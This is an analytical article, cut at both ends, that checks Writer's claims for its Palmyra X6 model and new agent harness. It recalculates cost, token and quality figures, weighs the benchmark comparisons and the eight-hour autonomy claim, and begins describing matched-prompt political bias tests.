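| OpenCode | 70.3 | 35.8% | 505,000 | $0.46 | $1.29 |
| Hermes | 66.3 | 29.2% | 387,000 | $0.42 | $1.43 |
| Goose | 68.0 | 32.1% | 560,000 | $0.68 | $2.10 |
| Codex | 68.6 | 22.3% | 522,000 | $0.53 | $2.38 |
| Nanobot | 61.8 | 28.5% | 1,422,000 | $1.17 | $4.09 |

These figures support Writer's central point that a harness can change the cost of a task several times over without a matching change in quality. But OpenCode, which cost more than twice as much as Claude Code, produced 29% more perfect results, so it could be the better choice when mistakes are expensive.

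A high share of cached input did not guarantee a low cost. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Nanobot read 86% of its input from the cache but still cost 62% more per task than Codex and scored lower.

The choice of model affected cost even more in *Harness-Bench*. With Claude Code as the harness, the average cost ranged from less than one cent with GLM-5.3-Flash to 35 cents with Kimi K3, and the cheaper model scored higher. In Writer's experiment, changing the harness affected cost more than changing the model, but its six models were much closer in cost.

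The size of the harness effect also depends on which harnesses are compared. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million tokens per solved task with each of the three harnesses tested. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent.

Much larger differences may result from inconsistent counting. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models with three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks and found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. But with the Qwen model, Goose's reported total comes to only about 750 tokens per turn, too few for a harness that resends its instructions and history. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause. In *Harness-Bench*, OpenCode used only about a third more tokens than Goose on average. For comparing Writer's harness with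 another, the token counts on the model provider's bill are therefore more reliable than each harness's own records.

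## The six-model test of the agent software

Ali and colleagues measured what the new harness saves by running 22 tasks on six models, once with the baseline loop and once with the new harness. The announcement's figures for cost, speed and quality come from this experiment.

### The design

Ali and colleagues used the same tasks, models, judges and prices in both halves of the experiment and changed only the software around the model. They settled the tasks and pass criteria before running either version. The tasks resemble customers' work on Writer's platform, such as asking questions about a contract, running a Playbook, calling outside software or making slides. One is a three-turn conversation about Medicare, and another is a multi-step research task.

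A panel of LLM judges scored how well each answer completed its task. Other judges scored coherence, communication and hallucination. The software recorded the tokens used in every turn, and Ali and colleagues calculated their cost from a fixed price table from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. They measured time from the first token of the response to the end of the task, which leaves out the initial wait.

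This design can show the effect of the whole harness but not of each part. A saving could come from a shorter system prompt, fewer turns, less retrieved text or any other change that Writer made. The two versions probably ran at different times. Ali and colleagues ran the baseline loop once and froze the results on 7 June 2026, but they don't say when or how often they ran the new harness. Between the runs, a provider could have made its service faster, and the same web search could have returned different pages.

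### The results

Across the six models, the average cost per task fell from $0.21 to $0.12, the median time from 48 to 27 seconds, and the number of tokens from 14,200 to 8,800. Quality rose from 0.78 to 0.81, which Ali and colleagues treat as no change because 22 tasks are too few to establish such a small gain.

The results by model were as follows. The quality column averages eight capabilities, and the last column gives scores for delegating work to sub-agents, which only the new harness can do:

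| Model | Cost per task | Change | Median time | Change | Quality | Sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.24 → $0.15 | −39% | 52 → 31 s | −41% | 0.785 → 0.858 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 | $0.19 → $0.13 | −33% | 49 → 29 s | −40% | 0.765 → 0.815 | 0.70 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | $0.18 → $0.07 | −61% | 60 → 27 s | −55% | 0.740 → 0.750 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.6 | $0.16 → $0.09 | −44% | 44 → 29 s | −33% | 0.710 → 0.679 | 0.42 |
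| GLM 5.1 | $0.21 → $0.11 | −47% | 47 → 29 s | −38% | 0.752 → 0.780 | 0.58 |
| Palmyra X6 | $0.25 → $0.12 | −52% | 50 → 26 s | −48% | 0.789 → 0.867 | 0.86 |

Every model became cheaper and faster with the new harness, and Ali and colleagues say that costs also fell on all 22 tasks. If the harness had made no difference, and each task had been equally likely to become cheaper or more expensive, all 22 would have become cheaper about once in four million experiments. The new harness therefore almost certainly reduces costs, though the size of the reduction is less certain.

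Ali and colleagues also conclude that the harness affected cost more than the choice of model did. In the baseline loop, switching from the most expensive model to the cheapest would have saved 36%, which is less than the average saving from the new harness. But in the new harness, the cheapest model costs 53% less than the most expensive one. A customer already using the new harness can still save a lot by choosing a cheaper model, if its quality is good enough.

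### Where the announcement's percentages come from

The three headline figures Writer announced for X6 match its row of the table. Cost fell 52%, from $0.25 to $0.12; time fell 48%, from 50 to 26 seconds; and the score rose 10%, from 0.789 to 0.867.

The percentages therefore compare X6 in the new harness with X6 in the old one, not with Palmyra X5 or a rival's model. Writer did not state this baseline in its announcement, and SiliconANGLE repeated the figures without it, so a reader could easily have mistaken them for the benefit of switching to X6.

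X6's saving is large partly because X6 was the most expensive of the six models in the baseline loop. In the new harness, Gemini Flash 3.5, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1 all cost less per task than X6, but the best of the three scored 0.087 lower on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to X6 in quality and cost 25% more.

For a customer who had been using Sonnet 4.6 in the old software, moving to X6 in the new harness would halve the cost, from $0.24 to $0.12. Nine of the 12 cents saved would come from the harness, which lowers Sonnet's own cost to $0.15, and the other three from the change of model. The same calculation can't be made for a customer moving from X5, because the test didn't include it. The test also didn't include GLM-5.2, X6's base model, so it can't show what Writer's post-training added.

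The claim about quality has the weakest support. Ali and colleagues recommended that Writer promote the efficiency gains, not the quality gains, because the sample was too small to establish a change in quality. In its announcement, Writer described quality as maintained across the six models but also advertised the 10% gain for X6.

### Why some models gained more than others

The stronger a model was in the baseline loop, the more its quality improved in the new harness. Ali and colleagues call this pattern "harness leverage" and report a correlation of 0.99 between the baseline scores and the gains, where 1 would be a perfect rising straight line. On the line fitted to the results, a model that starts 0.01 higher gains about 0.014 more, and a model that starts below about 0.73 loses quality. Only Qwen 3.6, which started at 0.71, lost quality.

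Ali and colleagues call the correlation suggestive because it is based on six models. Noisy baseline scores do not seem to explain it, since a model that was lucky in the baseline run would tend to show a smaller gain afterwards, which would weaken the correlation.

All six gains lie surprisingly close to the line, within about 0.004. If each capability has two or three tasks, changing one task's score by 0.1 would move a model's average by about 0.005, so one would expect a little more scatter from scores that LLM judges gave to so few tasks. Averaging several judgements could explain the close fit, since it would make the scores steadier, but six points can also line up by chance.

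Across the 48 combinations of model and capability, 30 quality scores rose by more than 0.02, 7 fell by more than 0.02, and 11 changed by 0.02 or less. Five of the seven drops were for Qwen 3.6, whose score for using outside tools fell the most, from 0.65 to 0.50. Gemini Flash 3.5 and GLM 5.1 had one drop each, also in tool use.

Ali and colleagues say the losses occurred because smaller models cannot handle a richer harness. That may be right for Qwen 3.6 and Flash 3.5, but GLM 5.1 is not small, and Willison describes it as similar in size to GLM-5.2. Training in tool use could matter as much as size.

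The sub-agent scores follow the same order as the baseline scores. X6 scored 0.86 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.85, and Ali and colleagues consider only these two reliable enough for delegation, but give no threshold. With 22 tasks spread over nine areas, each sub-agent score may rest on two or three tasks, so the 0.01 gap between them means little. It is unclear how the baseline loop, which has no sub-agents, handled the delegation tasks. It may have attempted them with a single agent, or the comparison may leave them out and cover slightly fewer than 22 tasks.

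### The research task that got worse

An average across all the tasks hides opposite changes in quality on two of them. The cost of the most expensive task, multi-step research, fell 46%, from $0.61 to $0.33, but its quality score also fell, from 0.80 to 0.60. The score for the Medicare conversation rose from 0.60 to 0.90, which Ali and colleagues attribute to sending the model less retrieved text and selecting it better.

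Ali and colleagues say that the smaller models caused the fall on the research task, but they don't publish each model's score on that task. If X6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 all stayed at 0.80, the other three must have dropped to an average of 0.40, assuming equal weights. A customer who wants X6 for research would need its individual score to know whether the problem affects X6.

One possible cause is that the new harness removed information the models needed. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that compressing the context cut two models' input by 54% and 77% but lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 percentage points. It suggests that the compressed histories may have lost requirements or details needed later. Writer's compaction probably did not start in a task this cheap, but its harness also shortens web pages and replaces a sub-agent's work with a summary, and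 either could lose a finding. Poor delegation is another possible cause, given that GLM 5.1, Flash 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 had the lowest sub-agent scores.

Ali and colleagues also propose measuring quality per dollar, which, like the definition of token maxing, leaves out the cost of mistakes. On this measure, the research task improved by 39% even though its quality fell, because its cost fell by a larger percentage.

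### Token counts that do not fit the costs

The reported costs seem too high for the reported token counts. Dividing $0.21 by 14,200 tokens gives about $15 per million, and dividing $0.12 by 8,800 gives about $14. Both are close to the $15 per million that Writer lists for Sonnet 4.6's output tokens, and well above the $8 it charges for X6's. Agents mostly use input tokens, which cost $2 to $3 per million on these models, so the average cost per token should be much lower.

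Ali and colleagues report a cost of $0.12 for X6, but at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, 8,800 tokens would cost $0.07 even if all of them were output. The 8,800 is an average across models, and X6 may have used more. It would have needed at least 15,000 tokens to reach $0.12.

The token counts are also small for tasks with several turns. The baseline loop's average is little more than one copy of its 12,000-token system prompt. Similarly, the new harness had a 7,886-token prompt in its test call for caching, which leaves only about 900 of its 8,800 tokens for the output and any further turns.

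The cheapest task that Ali and colleagues describe tests whether the agent can say what it is and refuse unsuitable requests. It cost $0.04 with the baseline loop and $0.02 with the new harness. At $3 per million tokens, one call with a 12,000-token prompt would cost $0.036, and one with 7,886 tokens would cost $0.024. This task therefore seems to use about as many tokens as Ali and colleagues report for the average task. But the average task cost five or six times as much, so it should have used several times as many tokens.

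The token figures may be medians, while the costs are averages that a few long tasks pull upwards. Ali and colleagues say that their time figures are medians but do not say which kind of average they used for tokens. The token figures could also be averages per call instead of per task. Missing tokens in the records are a less likely explanation, because they calculated the costs from the same records, so missing tokens would have reduced the costs too.

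Prices could explain part of the difference, since Ali and colleagues don't state the price they used for X6, which was not yet on sale in July. The lower prices in OpenRouter's *Writer* listing for Palmyra X5 would make the difference larger, because X6 would then have to use at least 20,000 tokens to reach $0.12.

The announcement allows a rough estimate of how many tokens a task on X6 actually used. Writer says that X6 produces 82 tokens per second and finishes a task in 26 seconds on average. That is about 2,100 output tokens, which cost 1.7 cents. The remaining 10 cents would buy about 51,000 input tokens, enough for five turns with a starting prompt of 7,900 tokens and 1,200 more added each turn. That would be plausible for an agent task, but the total is about six times the reported average.

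On this reading, the costs could be right even if the token figures measure something else. Ali and colleagues say completions per million tokens rose from 54.9 to 92.0, but in that case the figures for both versions of the software would be several times too high.

If the 7,886-token prompt is typical of the new harness, it is about 4,100 tokens shorter than the old system prompt. That alone might explain three quarters of the reported 5,400-token saving. Methods for managing long histories may have contributed much less, because most tasks ended within half a minute.

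The measured costs exclude caching discounts, although Ali and colleagues call the share of cached input the most powerful cost variable a harness controls. Caching would lower both bills and could make the percentage saved larger or smaller than 41%. The baseline loop sent a long system prompt on every turn, and a provider might have been able to cache much of it.

### Smaller differences in the figures

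Several other published figures change slightly on recalculation:

| Published result | Recalculated | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost fell by 41% | 45%, from $0.205 to $0.112, with all models weighted equally | Some models or runs had more weight |
| Quality rose from 0.78 to 0.81 | From 0.757 to 0.791, averaging the models' capability scores | The published figure may weight tasks equally instead of capabilities |
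| Quality per dollar rose by 82% | 76%, using the published 41% saving | Ali and colleagues used rounded dollar amounts |
| Six of seven losses in quality were in tool use, Playbooks and presentations | Five, with the others in writing and images | The authors may have grouped the capabilities differently |
| Correlation of 0.99 | 0.999 | The authors may have shortened the figure instead of rounding it |

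None of these reverses a result. The average cost matters most to a buyer, because a company that uses the six models in different proportions would save a different percentage.

### Which Palmyra X6 did Writer test?

Ali and colleagues ran the baseline on or before 7 June 2026. Lambert dates the first release of GLM-5.2, the base of the finished X6, to 13 June, so it is unclear which model appeared as "Palmyra X6" in the baseline results.

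The X6 in this test could have been an early version built on another base. Writer may already have been using the name for one of the models from the development runs that Du and colleagues describe. If both halves of the experiment used that version, the comparison is fair, but the results are for a model that customers can't buy.

Alternatively, Writer may have replaced the early version with the finished X6 before testing the new harness. Ali and colleagues say that the model identifiers were the same in both halves, but a company can put a new model behind an existing name. In that case the 52%, 48% and 10% would combine the effects of a new harness and a better model. Writer would have had about three weeks to train X6 between the release of GLM-5.2's weights and the paper's publication on 8 July, which seems long enough for such a short training run.

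The date may also apply only to the baseline software, and the X6 tests may have come later. That would fit the description of a "frozen" loop, but Ali and colleagues also say that they ran the baseline once and froze it on that date. Early access to GLM-5.2 is another possible explanation, though neither Writer nor Z.ai has mentioned any.

The quality scores are weak evidence that the model did not change. A line fitted to the other five models predicts that X6 would gain 0.080 from the new harness, and it gained 0.079. A switch to a better base model would probably have produced a larger gain. But the prediction is based on only five models. Writer could settle the question by giving the model version and test date for each half.

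### What one run can show

Ali and colleagues list these weaknesses in their experiment:

- 22 tasks are too few to measure changes in quality.
- They ran the baseline only once, so they don't know how much its results vary.
- LLM judges can be biased, even with fixed criteria.
- The dollar figures depend on one price table.
- The tasks resemble office work, and long coding tasks might give different results.
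- The correlation between baseline strength and gains rests on six models.
- The experiment compares only two harnesses, both made by Writer.
- Their comparison with other companies' harnesses relies on documents and source code, not on measurements.

They also disclose that they all work for Writer, which sells both the harness and X6.

The single baseline run matters more for quality than for cost. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models with three coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, repeating a run changed whether the agent passed on 13% of tasks, the same share as switching to another harness.

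Even a much larger test can mislead when it is run only once. Liu and Han ran one DeepSeek model on 445 tasks with three harnesses, which finished within 0.2 percentage points of each other in the first run. In the second, one harness fell 3.4 points behind another, a statistically significant gap. Writer's overall gain of 0.03 is about that size and comes from far fewer tasks, although averaging over six models reduces some of the noise.

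Costs also vary between runs. Where Liu and Han list a separate cost for each run on the hard tasks, the average cost changed by 7% to 32% from the first run to the second. A 33% saving for one model, such as Gemini 3.1, is therefore weak evidence on its own. The combined result is much stronger evidence because costs fell for all six models.

Independent studies of coding agents support the broad finding that harnesses affect cost more than quality. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested several harnesses on 100 coding tasks and found large differences in cost but little difference in accuracy. In Liu and Han's tests, with some models the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with another it cost three to four times as much. The order of the harnesses also changed from model to model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the harness with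 the shortest instructions used the most tokens because the agent took more steps.

Writer's saving was more consistent, perhaps because Writer compared an old version of its own software with a redesigned one. But redesigns don't always reduce costs. Liu and Han cite a study of another harness, in which token use nearly doubled over 35 successive releases without a significant gain in scores.

The evidence for harness leverage is weaker outside Writer's experiment. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model they ran in all three harnesses, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks with Claude Code, 37 with a minimal harness and 38 with OpenCode, so it gained nothing noticeable from a richer harness. A small version of Qwen 3.6 did slightly better with the minimal harness than with the other two, which agrees with Writer's result for Qwen, but in most comparisons the difference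 could have been due to chance.

Ali and colleagues promised to publish the 22 prompts with their pass criteria, the records of every turn, the price table, the judges' instructions and the settings of both harnesses. In July, the paper's Hugging Face page had no linked dataset, and Writer does not appear to have released the material since. The paper's October revision has the same headline results as the July abstract, but replaces a claim about "the full spread of the model menu" with a more precise comparison between the cheapest and most expensive models. It repeats the promise to publish the material but has no link to it. Outsiders could use the turn records to calculate the cost with caching and to check whether X6 lost quality on the research task.

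## What the capability scores show

The harness experiment compared two pieces of software using the same models. Writer evaluates X6 itself with an internal test of nine capabilities, reported in the announcement, and six public benchmarks, reported in the technical report. Both sets of results place X6 slightly ahead of better-known models, but they don't establish how much of X6's ability came from Writer's training and how much from GLM-5.2.

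### Nine capabilities of Writer's choosing

The announcement names five of the nine capabilities in Writer's internal evaluation, and all five also appear among the nine areas that Ali and colleagues tested in July, so the two could be versions of the same test. Ali and colleagues report these scores for three of the announced models in the new harness:

| Capability | Palmyra X6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 |
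|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing its own identity and limits | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Grounding and retrieval | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Content generation | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Playbooks | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Outside tools, through MCP | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Presentations | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Brand voice | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Images | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Sub-agents | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
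| Average of the nine | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.802 |
| Announced score | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

X6's average matches the announcement. The announced figure for Sonnet is slightly too high, since 0.857 rounds to 0.86, and the one for Gemini is too high by 0.03. Gemini's average of 0.765 in the baseline loop could explain its figure, since it rounds to 0.77, but Sonnet averaged only 0.785 there, so Writer can't have used baseline scores for every rival. The announcement also lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.86 and GPT-5.5 at 0.80, neither of which Ali and colleagues tested.

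Writer most likely ran a similar evaluation again before the launch, with more models and perhaps with changed tasks. X6 could have scored 0.87 both times. But if Writer reused X6's July score and ran new tests only on the rivals, the scores would not be directly comparable, and the 0.87 might belong to an early version of X6. Scores for each capability, with test dates, would show which happened.

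The image score is odd because X6 accepts only text, yet it beat two models that accept images. Another model may have handled the images. Writer (2026) lists image generation models separately from the models that run the agent on its page about model selection. Alternatively, the X6 tested in July may have had a different base that accepted images, as Writer's service did with Palmyra X5. If another model handled the images, part of X6's average measures that model's work, although leaving out the image score would change X6's lead over Sonnet very little.

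### A lead of 0.01

X6's announced lead over Opus 4.8 is 0.01, and Writer gives no error range. Rounding alone means the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02. The number of tasks matters more than rounding. If the evaluation had 22 tasks, as in July, a change of 0.22 in one model's score on one task would erase the lead. For comparison, changing the harness moved the average score on the Medicare conversation by 0.30.

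If the difference between two models' scores on the same task has a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% margin of error on the average difference across 22 tasks would be about 0.08. X6's lead of 0.10 over Gemini 3.1 would be just outside that margin, and its lead of 0.07 over GPT-5.5 would be inside it. Shrinking the margin to 0.01 would take about 1,500 tasks. The scores therefore support calling X6 roughly level with the two Claude models on this test, but not better.

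A tie would be enough for Writer's commercial argument, because Writer charges much less for X6 than Anthropic does for Opus. But the tie would be on tasks that favor X6. Writer says it trained X6 to excel at these capabilities inside Writer Agent, and Du and colleagues tracked its scores on internal datasets during development, whereas nobody tuned the rival models for the same tasks.

The harness may also suit some rivals better than others. GPT-5.5 scored 0.06 below Opus 4.8 in Writer's evaluation but only one point below it, 55 to 56, on Artificial Analysis's index. Ali and colleagues say they adopted several design patterns from Claude Code or checked them against it, which might help Claude models. This is only a guess, because the two tests also cover different work.

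The scores also depend on the grading criteria, which Writer has not published. An LLM judge can apply a criterion perfectly and still produce a misleading score if the criterion is too strict or too loose. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), an account of a model for professional office work, gives an example with six answers to a request for a board update, three complete and three incomplete. Two of the complete answers failed a criterion that required one particular phrase, in a particular order, and all three incomplete answers passed a criterion that required only "a useful forecast update".

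X6's scores for individual capabilities are more useful to a customer than its average of 0.87. It scored 0.91 for finding and using company information but 0.74 for presentations, so a sales team that mostly wants slides can expect weaker results than the average implies. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 scored no higher for presentations.

### The six public benchmarks

Du and colleagues treat public benchmarks as "merely as a sanity check and a guide" and put more weight on Writer's internal data. In their text they discuss results for four of the six:

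| Benchmark | What it tests | Reported result for X6 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Finding the right tools on real MCP servers and combining them to answer a request | 0.320 above the previous default model |
| FinanceBench | Answering questions about public companies from their financial filings | 0.305 above the previous default |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions that software can check, such as using a word exactly three times | 0.304 above the previous default |
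| BFCL Core | Choosing the right function and filling in its arguments, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 0.785, the highest of six models |
| Average of all six | | 0.765, the highest of six models |

The question about Harrow Foods' operating margin would fit FinanceBench. BFCL tests a narrower skill, such as calling the calculator with the right two numbers. MCP-Atlas is closest to what an agent does in Writer's product, because the model has to work out which tools it needs and use several of them.

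The three gains over the previous default are too large to be chance unless the tests were very small. On a pass-or-fail test with 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 0.07, so a gain of 0.304 would be more than four standard errors. Because these were the three largest gains and X6 led on all six benchmarks, its average gain must lie between 0.155 and 0.307, so the previous default averaged between 0.46 and 0.61.

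The comparison with five other companies' models is less clear. BFCL Core is the only benchmark on which Du and colleagues say X6 came first, and a model can have the best average without coming first on most tests. A rival that scored 0.80 on five tests and 0.55 on the sixth would average 0.758, below X6, while beating it on most tests. The rival could be the better choice for a customer whose work resembles those five tests.

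Du and colleagues ran these comparisons on Writer's own evaluation system and warn that scores from different harnesses are not directly comparable. For example, X6's 0.785 can't be compared directly with a figure from the public BFCL leaderboard. They averaged the previous default's scores over the available runs but don't say how many there were.

### Which model was the previous default?

Du and colleagues never name the "prior default" of Writer Agent. Palmyra X5 is the obvious candidate. SiliconANGLE describes X6 as an upgrade over X5, and an older Writer documentation page, *Choose a model*, recommended X5 for general-purpose tasks and as the replacement for five retired models. But neither these sources nor Writer's changelog entry for X6 identifies the model that ran Writer Agent before X6.

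If the comparison was with X5, it was between a model from April 2025 and one built on a base from June 2026. Open-weight models improved greatly in those 14 months, so Writer could have produced much of the gain by putting GLM-5.2 into its product unchanged.

The gain over the previous default has two parts:

X6 − previous default = (GLM-5.2 − previous default) + (X6 − GLM-5.2).

Du and colleagues report the total gain, which combines the benefit of choosing a better base model with the benefit of Writer's training. They compare X6 with its base, GLM-5.2, on truthfulness and safety, but not on the agent benchmarks. The benefit of Writer's training on those benchmarks is therefore unknown, and could be zero or negative. Writer could easily have measured it, because it already had GLM-5.2 running for the safety tests.

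### How Ultramarine reports its gain

Paper Instruments made the missing comparison for its own model, Ultramarine 1 Flash, which it trained from GLM-5.3 Flash with large-scale reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations. Most of these tasks have no single correct answer that software can check, so a judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the marks combine into the reward. Paper Instruments reports that Ultramarine beat GLM-5.3 Flash on all six of its knowledge-work benchmarks, by 4.1 points on average, while generating 6.5% fewer tokens.

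A buyer can see from those two numbers what the extra training achieved. A gain of 4.1 points is small compared with Writer's 0.3, or 30 points, but it excludes the benefit of the base model. It is also close to the gains of about 3.5 points that *LIMI* and *daVinci-Agency* reported for earlier GLM models on broader sets of tests.

If Writer's training added 0.04 to X6's average, that would account for between an eighth and a quarter of the improvement over the previous default. The actual gain could easily be smaller, because Writer's training was much lighter than Ultramarine's. It could be larger on tasks that closely resemble Writer's examples, as it was for *LIMI* on AgencyBench. Writer also hasn't published an equivalent of the token figure.

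Paper Instruments also sells the model it tested, so its results need outside confirmation as much as Writer's do. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 Flash and check that model's side of the comparison.

### Test questions in the training data

If any of the benchmark tasks in Writer's training data were also in the test sets, X6 was tested on questions it had been trained on. Du and colleagues do not list the benchmarks they drew on or describe a check for overlap. Their "leakage" filter is meant to catch a student model copying from the teacher's strategy, not overlap between training and test data.

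The two benchmarks where X6 gained most, MCP-Atlas and FinanceBench, cover subjects in Writer's training mix, which included two sets of MCP tool tasks and one set of financial research tasks. But X6 gained almost as much on IFBench, even though none of the six training categories was about following precise formatting instructions. Leaked questions would explain at most the first two gains, whereas a better base model would explain all three.

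The training was also probably too light for X6 to memorise much. Even if a third of a benchmark's questions had appeared in training, and X6's accuracy on those had risen by 0.10, its total score would have risen by only about 0.03.

Leakage is a bigger concern for X6's ranking than for its improvement over the previous default, because an advantage of 0.03 hardly matters against a gain of 0.3 but could decide which of six strong models comes first. Writer could check for this by removing the questions that appeared in both sets and rescoring all the models. It should also look for overlap with GLM-5.2's earlier training data, which may also have contained public test questions.

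### Eight hours without supervision

According to Writer, X6 can work unattended toward a single goal for up to eight hours without drifting off task. Writer describes no task that took this long and gives no success rate. Eight hours is about 1,100 times as long as the average task in the same announcement, which took 26 seconds.

The claim seems to conflict with Writer's own limits. No training example had more than 20 tool calls, 30 turns or 65,536 tokens, and the new harness stops each run after 50 turns.

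The training limits do not stop X6 from working longer if GLM-5.2 already could, and some evidence suggests that it could. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* placed GLM-5.2 second to Claude Opus 4.8 across three coding benchmarks with tasks that last for hours. In one of them, PostTrainBench, an agent fine-tunes four language models, which are then scored on seven tests. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives GLM-5.2 34.3% on this benchmark, about level with Opus 4.8 at 34.1%.

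Coding is a favourable case because an agent can run its program to see whether it works. An agent drafting a bank's campaign has no such test, so if it misreads the brief in the first hour, it could spend the next seven building on the mistake.

The harness's limit of 50 turns is harder to get around. At the advertised 82 tokens per second, eight hours of continuous writing would produce 2.4 million tokens. That is 36 times Writer's training length and more than twice the model's context window. Producing that many in 50 turns would require about 47,000 tokens per turn, far more than an agent normally writes.

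The agent could instead spend most of the time waiting. Suppose the bank's agent works for half an hour, waits seven hours for an overnight system to export last year's results, then works for another half an hour. The harness suspends the run during the wait and uses no tokens. The agent has pursued one goal for eight hours, but X6 has worked for only one of them.

Sub-agents are another possible explanation, but it requires more assumptions. If the main agent started one on each of its 50 turns, and each sub-agent could also take 50 turns, the sub-agents could make about 2,500 calls. At 11.5 seconds per call, that comes to about eight hours. The 50 summaries would take up only about 100,000 tokens in the main agent's context. Ali and colleagues do not say whether the 50-turn limit also applies to sub-agents, so this shows only that the arithmetic can work.

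Writer could also join several runs together. In July, it began testing a feature that lets one step of a Playbook call another Playbook. If each step starts a new loop, a long workflow could continue well past 50 turns. But a person would already have divided the work into steps, which removes much of the planning that makes a long task difficult. Writer may also have raised the limit for X6 since the harness paper's tests.

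A proper test would give X6 and GLM-5.2 the same long tasks in the same harness and record:

- how much of the time went on model calls, on tools and on waiting
- the number of turns, sub-agents and separate runs
- every human intervention, including approvals and restarts
- whether the agent still followed the original instructions at the end
- the quality of the finished work, judged by someone who didn't see which model produced it
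- all attempts, including the failures

Failures matter because small risks add up over a long run. An agent with a 99% chance of working for any ten minutes without a serious error has only a 62% chance of completing eight hours without one. One successful demonstration would justify the words "up to eight hours", but a customer couldn't learn from it what usually happens. Even ten successes out of ten would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level.

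### Outside tests and newer rivals

The Next Web warned about vendors measuring their own products when it reported Writer's efficiency figures. The warning applies equally to the capability scores. As of early December 2026, no outside organisation appears to have published a test of X6.

Limited access may be one reason. Writer's *models overview* documentation page first lists X6 among the models available through the company's API, but then names only X5 and X4 as available there. A tester who had to use Writer Agent would measure X6 and the harness together. That would suit a customer deciding whether to buy the whole product, but it would make X6 harder to compare with other models.

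Until someone tests X6, outside results for GLM-5.2 are probably the best guide to it, because Writer changed that model so little. GLM-5.2 did well. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it came second to Claude Fable 5 when people compared websites built by models and voted for the better one, with 1,593 Elo points to Fable 5's 1,654. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 would win about 59% of direct comparisons. These votes are about web development, though, and are little evidence of how well a model would keep to a bank's brand guidelines.

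Writer's list of rivals was already becoming outdated when X6 launched. Claude Sonnet 5 had become the default for most of Anthropic's business subscriptions about six weeks earlier, according to Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026). Writer compared X6 with GPT-5.5, although Du and colleagues used a version of the newer GPT-5.6 as the judge in one of their safety tests.

In October, Paper Instruments compared Ultramarine with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on its internal tests, and both beat Ultramarine by less than three points. Ultramarine outscored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on those tests and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $8.19 for Fable 5 and $2.09 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison did not include X6, but a customer looking for a cheap agent model in December would have to consider Ultramarine as well as X6.

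GLM-5.3, X6's closest relative, is now also a competitor. It leads GLM-5.2 by 261 points on GDPval-AA v2, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons between the two. Writer would need to show a similar gain over GLM-5.2 to establish that X6 is better than GLM-5.3 for professional work.

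## Tests of political bias and safety

Writer advertises X6 as the least politically biased model it evaluated, which matters to companies that publish the model's text under their own names. Du and colleagues support this claim with a study of bias and also test how X6 responds to dangerous requests. Both tests include GLM-5.2, the base model of X6, so they allow a direct comparison that the agent benchmarks lack.

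### Testing with matched prompts

People disagree about what a neutral answer to a political question would contain, so a single answer is poor evidence of bias. Testers therefore often use matched prompts, which are pairs of requests that differ only in political side. For example, one might ask for a short speech in favour of a higher minimum wage and the other for a short speech against it. If the model writes a persuasive speech for one side and a hedged one for the other, or refuses only one of the requests, it treats the sides differently, regardless of which policy is better.

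Du and colleagues used 556 families of matched prompts, 1,112 prompts in all. Some families varied a demographic group instead of a political side. They compared X6 with GLM-5.2 and four widely used models. They also used public benchmarks, questions about current facts and questions that are sensitive in China. To see whether the results held, they repeated and paraphrased prompts, extended some into longer conversations and changed the system message.

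The models produced 19,674 responses. Two LLM judges, from companies unconnected with Writer or Z.ai, gave 33,862 scores without being told which model had written each response. Two scores per response would have made 39,348, so some responses got only one score or none, perhaps because software can mark some of the benchmarks.

The choice of judge model can change the result. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of answers that two judges, Claude and GPT-5, graded differently. Claude's grades seemed to depend more than GPT-5's on whether the two answers matched in substance and quality. Du and colleagues included Anthropic's test among their benchmarks but don't report how often their own two judges agreed.

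They used three standard methods to separate real differences between the political sides from chance:

- The paired bootstrap draws prompt families at random, with repeats, and recalculates the average difference thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of those averages is the confidence interval.
- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test orders the pairs by the size of their difference and checks whether the larger differences mostly favour one side.
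- The Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows for the number of tests. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the model treated both sides alike. The correction sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than (*i*/*m*) × *q*, where *i* is its position and *q* is the share of false findings the testers will accept. That result and all those before it count as findings.

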